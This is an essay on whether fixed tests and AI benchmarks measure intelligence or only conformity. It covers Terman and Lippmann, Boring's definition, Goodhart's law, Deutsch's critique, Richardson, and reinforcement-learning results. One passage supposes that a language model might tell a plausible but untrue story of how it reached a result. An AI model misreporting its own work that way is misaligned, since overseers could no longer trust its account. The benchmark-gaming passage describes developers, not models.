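# Can fixed tests measure intelligence, or only conformity to the tester's expectations?

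## What an intelligence test is, and the objection to it

An intelligence test is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding which responses succeed. French and American psychologists built the first widely used ones in the early twentieth century to sort schoolchildren. The United States Army gave them to recruits in the First World War, and AI researchers now build similar tests to compare machines. Critics have objected for more than a century that a score measures how closely someone's answers match the tester's, which may not be the same as how intelligent that person is.

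In one item from the Stanford revision of the Binet scale, which the American psychologist Lewis Terman published in 1916, the examiner asks a child of twelve to define five words: pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. The child needs three good definitions to pass. The journalist Walter Lippmann quoted part of the answer key in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922). For pity, "to be sorry for some one" was correct, but "to help" and "mercy" were wrong. For justice, "It's what you get when you go to court" was correct, but "to be honest" was wrong.

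These rulings are defensible. Helping is something a pitying person does, not what pity is. But the child who called justice honesty came close to the first definition that Plato's *Republic* considers (and rejects), and it is hard to see that the child who mentioned the court understood more. Someone had to choose between the two answers, and Terman did so before either child answered.

A test of this kind is a fixed test, meaning that its tasks and scoring rule are settled before the test-taker responds. The scoring rule is whatever decides success, which may be an answer key, a computer program, a human judge or a goal such as winning the game. A scoring rule can leave some room for unexpected answers, though in Terman's test the amount of room depended on what he found plausible. Another of Terman's items described a neighbour who had been visited by a doctor, then a lawyer, then a minister,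 and asked what had happened in the house. The expected answer was a death. Terman also passed a child who said it was a wedding, with the doctor certifying the couple as fit to marry and the lawyer drawing up the settlement. He had doubts about a story in which a husband and wife fought, the lawyer divorced them and the minister came to marry one of them to somebody else, because he thought it logical but too far-fetched.

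AI researchers call a fixed test for comparing systems a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the usual parts: a dataset of questions, labels that mark some responses as true or desired, and a metric that turns the results into a score. The labels, known as "ground truth", serve as an answer key. The key is often strict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (AI systems that produce text) and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which accepts a response only if it is identical to the stored answer. Exact matching was the only scoring method in 40.7% of the benchmarks.

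A child's vocabulary test is meant to measure something more general than knowledge of the words on it. The attribute a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability, is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that construct and not something else. According to Bean and colleagues, a model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, while a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of validity, and nearly half of the definitions the articles gave for their constructs were contested. Lippmann made much the same complaint in 1922.

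### The quarrel in *The New Republic*

The army had tested about 1.7 million men, and some writers concluded from the results that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen. Lothrop Stoddard repeated their claim in his book *The Revolt Against Civilization*. Lippmann replied with six articles in *The New Republic*, later reprinted together as *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922). The first, *The Mental Age Of Americans* (1922), called Stoddard's claim nonsense rather than inaccurate or incorrect, and explained why by describing how psychologists had made the scale.

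Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who began intelligence testing, had tried for years to define intelligence and had given up. His practical job was to pick out the children in Paris schools who needed special classes. He collected questions and puzzles that he hoped would require intelligence, tried them on about two hundred children, and assigned each one to the age at which about 65 to 75 percent of children could do it. A mental age of seven then meant the ability to do what most of those seven-year-olds could do. Terman followed the same method in California with about 2,300 people. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a five-year-old who performs like an average four-year-old has an IQ of 80. Because the average performance of a group sets the scale, Lippmann compared Stoddard's remark to saying that the average mile is three quarters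 of a mile long.

The tester guessed that a puzzle called for intelligence and wrote the key to it. He then used children's pass rates to decide whether to keep the puzzle and at what age to place it. Neither step compared the puzzle with intelligence itself, because nobody had an independent example of intelligence to use. Lippmann made this point when he denied that the test is a measure like a foot rule. People had learned to isolate length in anything, whether soldiers or bricks, and could check any ruler against a standard foot in Washington, but they had no agreed definition of intelligence and no standard object for it. As an analogy, he described a man without scales who sorts pebbles by lifting them two at a time. The man can rank them accurately from light to heavy but still can't say what any of them weighs.

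The pebble-sorter comparison is perhaps kinder to the tests than Lippmann intended, since the sorter is at least responding to weight. Lippmann doubted that anyone could show the testers were responding to intelligence. He suggested that a panel of sports experts could devise an hour of sprinting, jumping and clock golf on an empty lot, and the scores would fall into a tidy curve. To show that they had measured athletic ability, the panel would still have to show that the high scorers succeeded in athletics. The equivalent evidence for intelligence tests was thin. Terman's IQs correlated with teachers' ratings of school work at only 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Lippmann allowed that the teachers might be the ones in error. He also granted that a child who makes much the same score year after year must be showing "some genuine capacity", but he thought nobody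 yet knew whether it was a capacity to pass tests or to deal with life.

Terman replied in December 1922 with *The Great Conspiracy*, which was mostly sarcastic but made some good points. Lippmann had argued that the army's share of "A" men, about 4½ percent, came from the time limits, which the psychologists had set so that five percent or fewer would finish. Terman replied that 510 men had taken the test under both regular and double time, and that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.965. Doubling the time therefore hardly changed how the men ranked. But the committee had still decided how many men could finish, which was Lippmann's point. On the main question, Terman conceded more than his tone suggests. He wrote that whether success in classifying schoolchildren shows that the tests test intelligence "depends upon one's definition of intelligence", and that every tester agreed the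 scores reflected native ability plus other things.

### What Boring's definition gained and gave up

Another psychologist, Edwin Boring, wrote the sentence that people remember from the testers' side. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, his 1923 article in the same magazine, held that measurable intelligence must "at the start" mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. This definition directly addresses Lippmann's complaint that nobody has defined intelligence, although Boring wrote the article before Lippmann's series appeared.

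He gained a subject that he could study without first settling what a mind is, because several observations about test scores hold whatever intelligence turns out to be. People in a large group differ widely in their scores. When they retake a test, they can't change their scores much, however hard they try. Roughly the same people do well on a different test. Children improve until about fourteen on average, and keep about the same rank among their peers.

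The definition also let Boring ask how any other ability is related to intelligence, by comparing people's performance in the two. The separate parts of a test, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, correlated with one another less closely than whole tests did. Boring explained this by supposing that each part draws on a common factor and a special ability of its own, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. The definition is more than wordplay because the parts might have shown no correlation at all, in which case "what the tests test" would have been a mix of unrelated abilities.

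Boring admitted that the ordinary sense of "intelligence" is much broader than his definition, and he wished that psychologists had picked a technical term instead. His definition excluded knowledge, skill, and careful work at a slow pace. When some competent army surgeons rated low in the army's tests, he explained that they had less of the "common factor" and had become competent later than quicker men would have.

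Boring's definition had another drawback, which he did not dwell on. If intelligence is what the tests test, it makes little sense to ask whether the tests measure it correctly. One can still ask whether a new task belongs with the old ones. By Boring's rule, for example, a maze for an animal is a test of intelligence only if performance in it correlates with the common factor. Terman had already chosen test items in a similar way. He divided children by their IQ on the whole scale and kept an item only if the high group passed it decidedly more often than the low group. An item that required some quite different kind of intelligence would have failed this check and been dropped. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, calls the process "degenerate bootstrapping": psychologists used definitions, tests and checks on the tests to refine one another, with nothing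 truly independent to correct them. He observes that the makers of thermometers started in a similar circle but got out of it because better instruments and a better understanding of heat improved each other.

The newsletter Notes from the Circus concludes that Boring "conceded the whole game". I think that is too strong, because Boring offered his definition only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend" it.

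But correlation with existing tests could extend it only to things that resembled those tests. Extending it to anything else would require a reason to think that some performance shows intelligence that the tests miss, and the definition doesn't provide one.

### The conformity objection

A critic can take Boring's definition as a confession. If doing well in the tests is all that the testers mean by intelligence, and the testers decide what doing well is, then the score seems to measure agreement with the testers. Set out in steps, the conformity objection runs:

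1. A fixed test settles which responses will succeed before anyone responds.
2. The people who settle this can draw only on what they already know, expect or value.
3. So a high score shows that someone's responses met the testers' expectations.
4. Intelligence includes the power to exceed, revise or refuse expectations.
5. So a score on a fixed test shows conformity and not intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. A response can meet the tester's expectations and also be intelligent, as is presumably true of most correct answers to arithmetic problems. Critics who use the argument fill this gap in different ways, and so make three different claims.

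The definitional reading holds that a score measures only conformity to the answer key, and that a better key would only be a different set of expectations to match. The evidential reading is milder and holds that a score is weak evidence of intelligence, because coaching, memory or a knack for guessing what examiners want can produce the expected answer, and a thoughtful child can give an answer that the key leaves out. Lippmann held roughly this view. The causal reading holds that testing people, and training them to the test, suppresses the intelligence that the test was supposed to measure. Lippmann feared something like this too. He expected schools to grade the child who had fallen behind "instead of fighting the causes of his backwardness", and to leave the child with a permanent sense of inferiority.

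A reply to one of these claims may not answer the others. If children who score well at ten turn out to be the better engineers at forty, that is strong evidence against the evidential reading. It doesn't count against the causal reading, since all the children might have become better engineers without the testing, and a defender of the definitional reading can answer that engineering firms also reward expected answers. If pupils who sit many tests stay as inventive as pupils who sit none, that is evidence against the causal reading but not the other two.

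People often cite Goodhart's law here. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examination performance in 1997.

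The vocabulary item shows how this happens. Among children who have never seen it, those who can define "pity" probably know more words and use them better, so the answer is fair evidence of their wider grasp of language. But if a school place depends on the result, parents may get hold of the key and drill "to be sorry for some one" into their children. Scores then rise without any improvement in the children's grasp of language, and the item mostly separates the coached from the uncoached. Terman anticipated this and supplied sixteen spare items for examiners to use when coaching had spoiled the regular ones. AI companies have the same incentive as the parents. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

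All this directly supports the evidential reading, because a score is weaker evidence once people have aimed at it. It supports the causal reading only if a critic adds that drilling displaces real learning, or teaches children to stop thinking once they have found the wanted answer, since Goodhart's law is only about the measure getting worse. It doesn't support the definitional reading. A measure can stop being good only if it was good before, so anyone who appeals to Goodhart's law has already granted that scores carried some information about intelligence before people aimed at them.

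Some critics, most prominently the physicist David Deutsch, hold that no fixed test can measure intelligence, because the central power of intelligence is to create what no tester could have specified beforehand. Defenders of testing hold that scores imperfectly reflect a real ability, and that evidence from outside the test can show how well they reflect it. Others hold that intelligence is always relative to a chosen standard. On this view, a score can show success by that standard, and there is no intelligence independent of all standards that the score fails to measure.

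## The case that no fixed test can measure intelligence

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, takes his view of intelligence from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then looking for errors in them, rather than by extracting it from observations. Deutsch thinks that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a person, would have to do the same, so nobody could say in advance which of its outputs would count as successes. He first set this out in *Creative Blocks*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. He says more about tests in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*.

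### Why Deutsch thinks a thinker has no answer key

Deutsch starts from the way people learn from one another. A child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To do the same the next day with different wood, the child has to guess that the adult wants a fire and how each step helps to make one. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to criticise them. Deutsch reserves "thinking" for processes that create explanations like this. In his view, statistical updating isn't enough, because it can only choose among or adjust guesses that someone has already made.

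He then says the same about goals. People looking for understanding do search through possible ideas, but their goals are ideas too, and they invent and revise them along the way. A chemist who wants a better dye may notice that a useless residue kills bacteria, and spend the next ten years studying the residue. Anyone scoring her on the quality of her dyes would have recorded a decline.

The third step is the claim in *Creative blocks* that the ability that sets human brains apart cannot be specified the way other features of programs are. A programmer can easily specify a program that converts temperatures by listing the right output for each input. If they instead wanted a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, they could list acceptable explanations. But then they would have done the explaining themselves, and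 a program that printed one of those explanations would have created nothing new. Readers quoted and disputed this passage in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

From these premises Deutsch concludes that an AGI would have "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". He uses chess as an example. A chess program searches a tree of possible continuations for one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is too large to search completely, and he says every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from better confining the search to branches likely to reach that goal. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decline to play, decide halfway through that the most interesting move was better than the winning one, or invent another game. The chess program can't consider any of these options,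 and Deutsch thinks this inability is what makes it play so well.

If the ability to refuse is part of thinking, a tester might try to test for it. Deutsch gives an example he calls paradoxical, a school with compulsory lessons in disobedience and an end-of-term exam, presumably with extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who stays home to earn the credit is doing what the school wants.

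The paradox is narrower than Deutsch suggests, because it depends on telling the pupils what earns the marks. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported a test of disobedience in which he told forty men that they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Twenty-six went to the end of the scale and fourteen refused to go on. Milgram had decided beforehand what would count as disobedience, but that didn't turn the fourteen refusals into compliance. His experiment doesn't give Deutsch's opponents a test for thinking, though, since a program could refuse instructions at random.

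### Measuring intelligence and building it

Deutsch claims that no fixed test can establish whether something thinks. He also claims, more explicitly, that nobody will create an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He writes that this technique "will have to be dropped", and he expects that any testing while someone is creating an AGI could be counterproductive and even immoral, as he thinks it is in the education of children. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists the blunter claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

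Either claim could be true without the other. Parents can measure a child's height against a mark on the wall, though they can't make her taller by training her to reach it. A process may also produce an ability while selecting for something else, as in Deutsch's own account of human origins. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody innovated, so the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the brain. Instead, preserving their elders' knowledge helped people pass on their genes. This took creativity, because a child has to work out what an elder is doing in order to copy it. If he is right, natural selection has already produced thinkers while favouring something close to conformity. Deutsch objects to running a similar process in a computer because it would cause vast suffering and might produce a society in which nothing ever changes, but he doesn't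 say that it must fail.

Deutsch uses the same history as evidence for the causal reading of the conformity objection, that testing suppresses intelligence. He argues that early societies used reward and punishment to make children unable even to want anything new, and that by adulthood they had in effect become AIs. This is a very strong claim about people who left no records of how they raised their children. Technology could also have changed slowly because populations were small and scattered and kept losing what they had learned. Deutsch mentions population size but thinks it has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens as an example.

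### Richardson on the culture of the testers

The British psychologist Ken Richardson makes a similar claim about IQ tests without relying on a theory of creativity. In *What IQ Tests Test* (2002), he argued that scores differ mainly because some people's backgrounds prepare them better for the test. Item writers draw on the vocabulary of their own class and culture and on its ways of setting out information. They also keep items that correlate with success at school, where the same background helps. Confidence and anxiety during the test account for some of the remaining differences. On this view, a high score largely reflects how close the test-taker is to the designers' culture.

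Richardson applied this argument even to Raven's Matrices, a test of completing grids of abstract shapes that psychologists have often considered fairly free of cultural influence. He pointed out that being used to reading across and down a page helps people do the test. In a 1991 experiment, he kept the logic of Raven's problems but rewrote them around familiar social situations, and children did better on his version.

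That is good evidence that the form of a test can hide a child's reasoning ability. But Richardson found the hidden reasoning by giving the children another fixed test, whose right answers he had set beforehand. If a score could show only agreement with the tester, his version would have shown only that the children agreed with Richardson more than with Raven. His experiment therefore supports the evidential reading, that a score is weak evidence, and is hard to reconcile with the definitional one.

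Richardson's thesis depends on factual claims that could prove false. If IQ scores predict how well people do their jobs, as many psychologists believe and he disputes, then the scores reflect something that matters outside the testing room. He can reply that employers share the testers' culture. Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on facts about class or schooling, so it would apply equally to a test written by someone in a child's own family.

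### What a pass shows if a thinker may refuse

Someone who can think but refuses a test gets no marks, so a low score can't prove that a person is unable to think. It doesn't follow that a high score also proves nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that there are 100,000 programs and that 1,000 of them can think. Half of the thinkers find the test tedious and refuse it, and the other 500 pass. Of the 99,000 programs that can't think, one in a thousand, or 99, pass anyway. Thinkers then account for 500 of the 599 passes, or about 83 percent. If every thinker had cooperated, the figure would have been 91 percent. Mass refusal therefore only slightly weakens a pass as evidence that a program can think, but it does far more to weaken a failure as evidence that a program can't, because 500 thinkers are now among those that didn't pass.

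But suppose that half of the programs that can't think also pass. There are now 50,000 passes and only 1 percent belong to thinkers, the same share as in the whole population, so the tester learns nothing from a pass. The value of a pass as evidence depends on how easily something can pass without thinking, which a thinker's freedom to refuse barely affects. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, but engineers then found a way to do it without. Deutsch's description of how chess programs work is therefore a better argument against tests than his point that an AGI might not care to play. But it supports the evidential reading, and how strongly it does so will vary from test to test.

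Deutsch would probably not accept this arithmetic, because he denies that evidence makes theories more probable, but the same point can be made in Popper's terms.

### Whether a follower of Popper can reject tests

Deutsch can deny that there is a criterion of thinking and still accept Popper's view that knowledge grows when people expose their theories to tests that could refute them. Those tests apply to theories, and passing one doesn't show that a theory is true, because Popper denied that there is any criterion of truth.

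This still leaves many uses for fixed tests. To test the theory that a program only repeats stored answers, a tester can write a new problem and decide what will count as a solution before giving the program the problem. If the program solves it, that counts against the theory. The program might still only be recombining familiar methods, so the tester can then look for a problem that no familiar method solves. None of these results would prove that the program thinks, but someone who follows Popper can't ignore them, because each one removes an explanation of the program's success that doesn't involve thinking.

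The theory that a program does think is harder to test. A thinker may win the game, lose it on purpose, refuse to play or invent a different one, so no score seems able to refute the claim. Popper regarded theories that no observation could refute as unscientific. Deutsch's solution, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is to ask for an explanation of where the knowledge in a program's output came from, especially whether the program created it or the programmers put it there. People can answer that for a simple chatbot by reading the code and finding the stored replies. The question is much harder to answer for a modern language model, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers that a training process has set and that nobody fully understands.

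The argument from dark matter has a similar gap. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what they imply and compare the results with existing data. Random search would be hopelessly slow, as another commenter replied, so the proposal doesn't explain how to build an AGI. But it does show that a tester can recognise a correct answer without knowing it in advance. For example, someone who asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 can check the reply "89 and 97" by multiplying them. Deutsch's argument therefore works against a test that consists of a list of answers, but not against one that consists of a way of checking them.

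He could reply that agreement with data is too low a standard. A theory that invisible goblins push the galaxies around, each with exactly the force that astronomers' measurements require, agrees with all the data and explains nothing. Scientists reject it because it is a bad explanation, and no one has written down a complete rule for telling good explanations from bad ones. That seems right, and it means that checking against data can rule an explanation out but can't show that it is a good one. Checking by scientists has the same limit, except that scientists can change their minds about what a good explanation looks like.

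### What Deutsch accepts as evidence

Deutsch thinks that intelligence can be detected. He shares what he takes to be Turing's view, that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", though he calls this only a partial ability to recognise success. Since people see only behaviour, Deutsch is granting that behaviour can be evidence of thinking, even though nobody has specified in advance which behaviour it will be.

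Deutsch conceded more on 24 September 2025, in a public conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman asked him to imagine that a future language model, which Altman called GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the theory that physicists want in order to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. The model could also tell the story of how it had done so, including the problems it had thought about and why it had decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether this would convince him. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

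Some people reported this as agreement on a benchmark. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* described it as a definitive test, and a post that SlashGear reproduced called it a potential benchmark. But a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as success, and neither Altman nor Deutsch gave one. Quantum gravity has no answer key, so physicists would have to read the theory and judge it. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, argues that even they couldn't settle the matter without experiments.

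The story is also essential to the example. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch later explained that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations. If OpenAI now made quantum gravity a benchmark and told its models to solve it, a model would be working on the problem because someone had assigned it. The model might still produce a brilliant theory, but part of the evidence Deutsch wanted would be missing. Language models are also good at writing plausible stories, including stories about themselves, so someone would have to check the model's account against what it actually did.

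Windows Central objected that a system which solved quantum gravity might not be general, because it might not be good at a wide range of other things. Deutsch's account of computation provides an answer. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. He infers that anything able to create explanations at all can in principle create any explanation that a person can, so one real case would be enough to show that a system is general. This inference is doubtful, because a computer's ability to run any program doesn't show that the program it is running can learn any subject. A system might be able to create explanations in physics but lack what it needs to understand a family quarrel.

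Deutsch has also said that he once thought a machine would need general intelligence to hold an open-ended conversation. Language models now hold such conversations, and he doesn't regard them as AGIs. In one way this helps his case, since a machine met a careful thinker's confident criterion without, on his view, thinking. But it should also make him less sure that we'll know an AGI when we see one, and less sure about his quantum gravity example. A critic could reasonably suspect that he would withdraw that example too if a language model met it. He can reply that he gave his answer publicly and in advance, which is roughly what Popper asked of people who put forward theories.

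These concessions leave Deutsch with a narrower position than the claim that no test can measure intelligence. He accepts that an achievement can show intelligence when people judge it afterwards by standards they are free to revise, but he rejects judging it by a rule fixed beforehand. Many actual tests fall between the two. When a human judge does the scoring, the tester has fixed who will decide but not everything that may impress them, and Deutsch's objection weakens as the judge gets more freedom.

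### Goertzel and Pinker on goals and partial progress

Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI as a research field, answered *Creative Blocks* in 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed with Deutsch that AGI is possible, but he blamed the delay on weak computers, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting many components, such as memory, learning and perception, to work together, rather than on a lack of Popperian philosophy. If creativity arises from a combination of abilities like these, researchers can study and improve them separately, and progress in AI may also be progress in AGI.

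Goertzel has also proposed specific tests. In one, a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as human students do and obtains a degree. This is a fixed test in a loose sense, since the university sets the requirements, but it lasts for years and involves many judges and situations that nobody planned. It also requires a fair amount of conformity, because the robot must obey the university's rules throughout, and Deutsch could object that some of the best thinkers drop out.

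Goertzel now leads the AGI Society, according to Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both suggested that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed. If people give up fixed criteria and trust that everyone will know an AGI when they see one, the head of a company that sells AI chips can say that he has seen one, and critics have no definite standard for challenging his claim.

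The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees with Deutsch about goals. The two discussed artificial intelligence, among other subjects, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker had already defined intelligence in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal. He said that goals are not part of intelligence, because being clever is different from wanting something. If he is right, a machine's refusal to play chess is evidence of what it wants. To learn about its intelligence, a tester can fix the goal and see how well the machine pursues it when familiar methods fail.

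Pinker's definition fits many ordinary judgements. A bored student who walks out of an exam hasn't shown more intelligence than one who stays and solves the hardest problem in a new way. The definition also covers much of what Deutsch says about changing objectives, since someone who pursues a large goal has to invent smaller ones and abandon those that don't work. It fits the chemist's case less well. If she had kept looking for a dye because a dye was the goal, most people would think she had missed something, and that noticing it would have been intelligent. Pinker could say she had a larger goal, such as making something useful, and that the residue served it. Perhaps she did, but an observer could say that about almost any change of mind, and a tester who had set the dye as the goal would still have marked her down for abandoning it.

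### Whether training towards an objective can produce new ideas

Computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley provided the best-known experimental support for Deutsch's construction claim in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), though they weren't testing that claim. They used simulated evolution to produce controllers for a small wheeled robot in a maze. Each controller was a small neural network that turned readings from the robot's sensors, which detected walls and the direction of the goal, into movement. In each round the computer tested many networks, kept the better ones and made altered copies of them.

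Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of deciding which networks were better. The ordinary method rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. This can fail because a dead end may lie just across a wall from the goal, and a robot that drives into it scores higher than one that has started on the longer route around. The other method, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing far from where other robots had finished. Once enough robots had finished in a dead end, going there earned no further reward. Lehman and Stanley also ran evolution with random selection as a control.

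| Way of selecting networks | Medium maze: successful runs | Hard maze: successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the method that aimed at the goal needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, while novelty search needed about 18,000. In the hard maze, aiming at the goal worked no better than choosing at random.

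This is a clear case where training towards an objective prevented a system from reaching it, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without fixed criteria. Lehman and Stanley had to choose a measure of novelty, and they used the robot's final position, which suits a maze. When they removed the outer walls, so that a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, novelty search rarely succeeded and did not do significantly better than the ordinary method. They also needed a fixed test of success to know that novelty search had worked, and for that they used reaching the goal, the same objective they had dropped from the training. The experiment therefore supports a weak form of Deutsch's construction claim, that aiming straight at an objective can fail, but not his measurement claim.

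Recent language models are evidence on the other side. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model wrote a group of attempts at each of many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. A simple program compared the final answers with the correct one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. It also began to write longer solutions and re-examine its own steps, although the researchers had given it no examples of this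 and no reward for it.

Deutsch's remark about chess programs suggests a less impressive explanation of these results, that training merely narrowed the model's search to the branches that lead to reward. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found some support for this by comparing models before and after such training, with different numbers of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many. The training had apparently mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and had stopped them from finding some others. A group at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025), in which longer training on a wider range of tasks produced models that solved some problems the original had never solved in any number of attempts. Neither result settles how much such training can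 add to a model's abilities.

The way this training works gives us reason to expect some limit. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt receives the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can therefore only strengthen an idea that the model has already produced at least once. The maze had the reverse problem, because the robots got plenty of reward for driving the wrong way. Developers can help by supplying easier problems that lead up to the hard one, but nobody knows which problems would lead up to quantum gravity.

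That would be a serious obstacle to an AGI if the ideas that matter never turn up among a model's attempts. Whether they do depends on what the model learned from the enormous amount of human writing it first trained on, and we can't tell that in advance from Deutsch's argument. In his reply to Altman, Deutsch does say what would count against him. If a language model trained largely on checkable answers worked out quantum gravity and truthfully explained why it had chosen the problem, he would have to call it an AGI and give up his claim that nobody can build one by training a program to meet a testable objective.

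## The case that tests measure a real ability

An optician's eye chart is a fixed test, and almost everyone would agree that it measures eyesight rather than agreement with the optician. The optician knows the letters in advance, and the patient passes a line by giving the expected answers, but some patients read further down the chart than others because their eyes are better. Someone with poor eyesight can pass by memorising the chart. An optician who finds out will change the letters, because the patient's eyesight is worse than the result suggested.

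Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the two isn't enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, because learning to read doesn't make a child's feet grow. People who defend intelligence tests think reasoning ability exists and causes differences in test scores, as eyesight does on an eye test.

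On this account, the conformity objection fails because, although the tester decides which answers count as right, the tester doesn't decide who can find them. If children's scores differ because their reasoning ability differs, the scores measure reasoning ability. But defenders who argue this way must claim that intelligence exists apart from the tests and causes the scores, which Boring's definition had let them avoid.

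### Validating a test without a standard

Lippmann complained that intelligence has no standard object like the standard foot in Washington. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the best-known answer. It came after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years deciding what testers should investigate before they publish a test.

The committee distinguished four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both require an outside criterion. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the investigator gives the test, independently measures what it should predict, and computes the correlation. For example, an air force might compare trainees' scores with whether they later qualify as pilots. A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of some subject, as the words in a spelling test should be. None of these types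 is enough to validate an intelligence test, because no single outcome is what people mean by intelligence and nobody can list all the tasks that make it up.

The fourth type, construct validity, is for attributes like this. The tester states a theory of how the attribute relates to other things and checks its predictions. If a test measures reasoning ability, scores should rise during childhood, fall after a night without sleep, and correlate better with other reasoning tests than with tests of colour vision. If a prediction fails, the tester has to decide whether the fault lies in the test, the theory or the experiment, and a tester who wants to keep the test can keep blaming the other two. Scientists in other fields have the same freedom, and their colleagues usually judge them by whether the revised theory predicts anything new.

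Cronbach and Meehl also saw that the procedure looks circular. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because its results agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but by 1955 they trusted it over those opinions. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists asked what had misled the teachers or held the child back. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was legitimate, because people had likewise first trusted thermometers because they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over it.

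### How thermometers came to correct the sense of heat

The early makers of thermometers had a problem much like the psychologists', which the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang described in detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check a thermometer, they needed to know the true temperature of something, which they could only learn from a thermometer they already trusted.

People first judged temperature by touch. In the seventeenth century they made thermoscopes, glass tubes with no meaningful numbers on them, in which a liquid moved when the instrument warmed up. People trusted thermoscopes somewhat because the liquid's movement mostly matched what they felt, going one way near a fire and the other way in snow.

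People could then use the thermoscope to correct judgments made by touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bowl, so people had a reason to trust it over touch, which gave conflicting results for the same water.

To put numbers on a thermometer's scale, people needed fixed points, and they chose events such as the freezing and boiling of water. But the boiling point varied with air pressure and with the amount of air dissolved in the water. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then didn't boil until it reached about 112 degrees Celsius. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, where the temperature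 was steadier. Investigators discovered these variations using thermometers that other people had marked using the boiling point.

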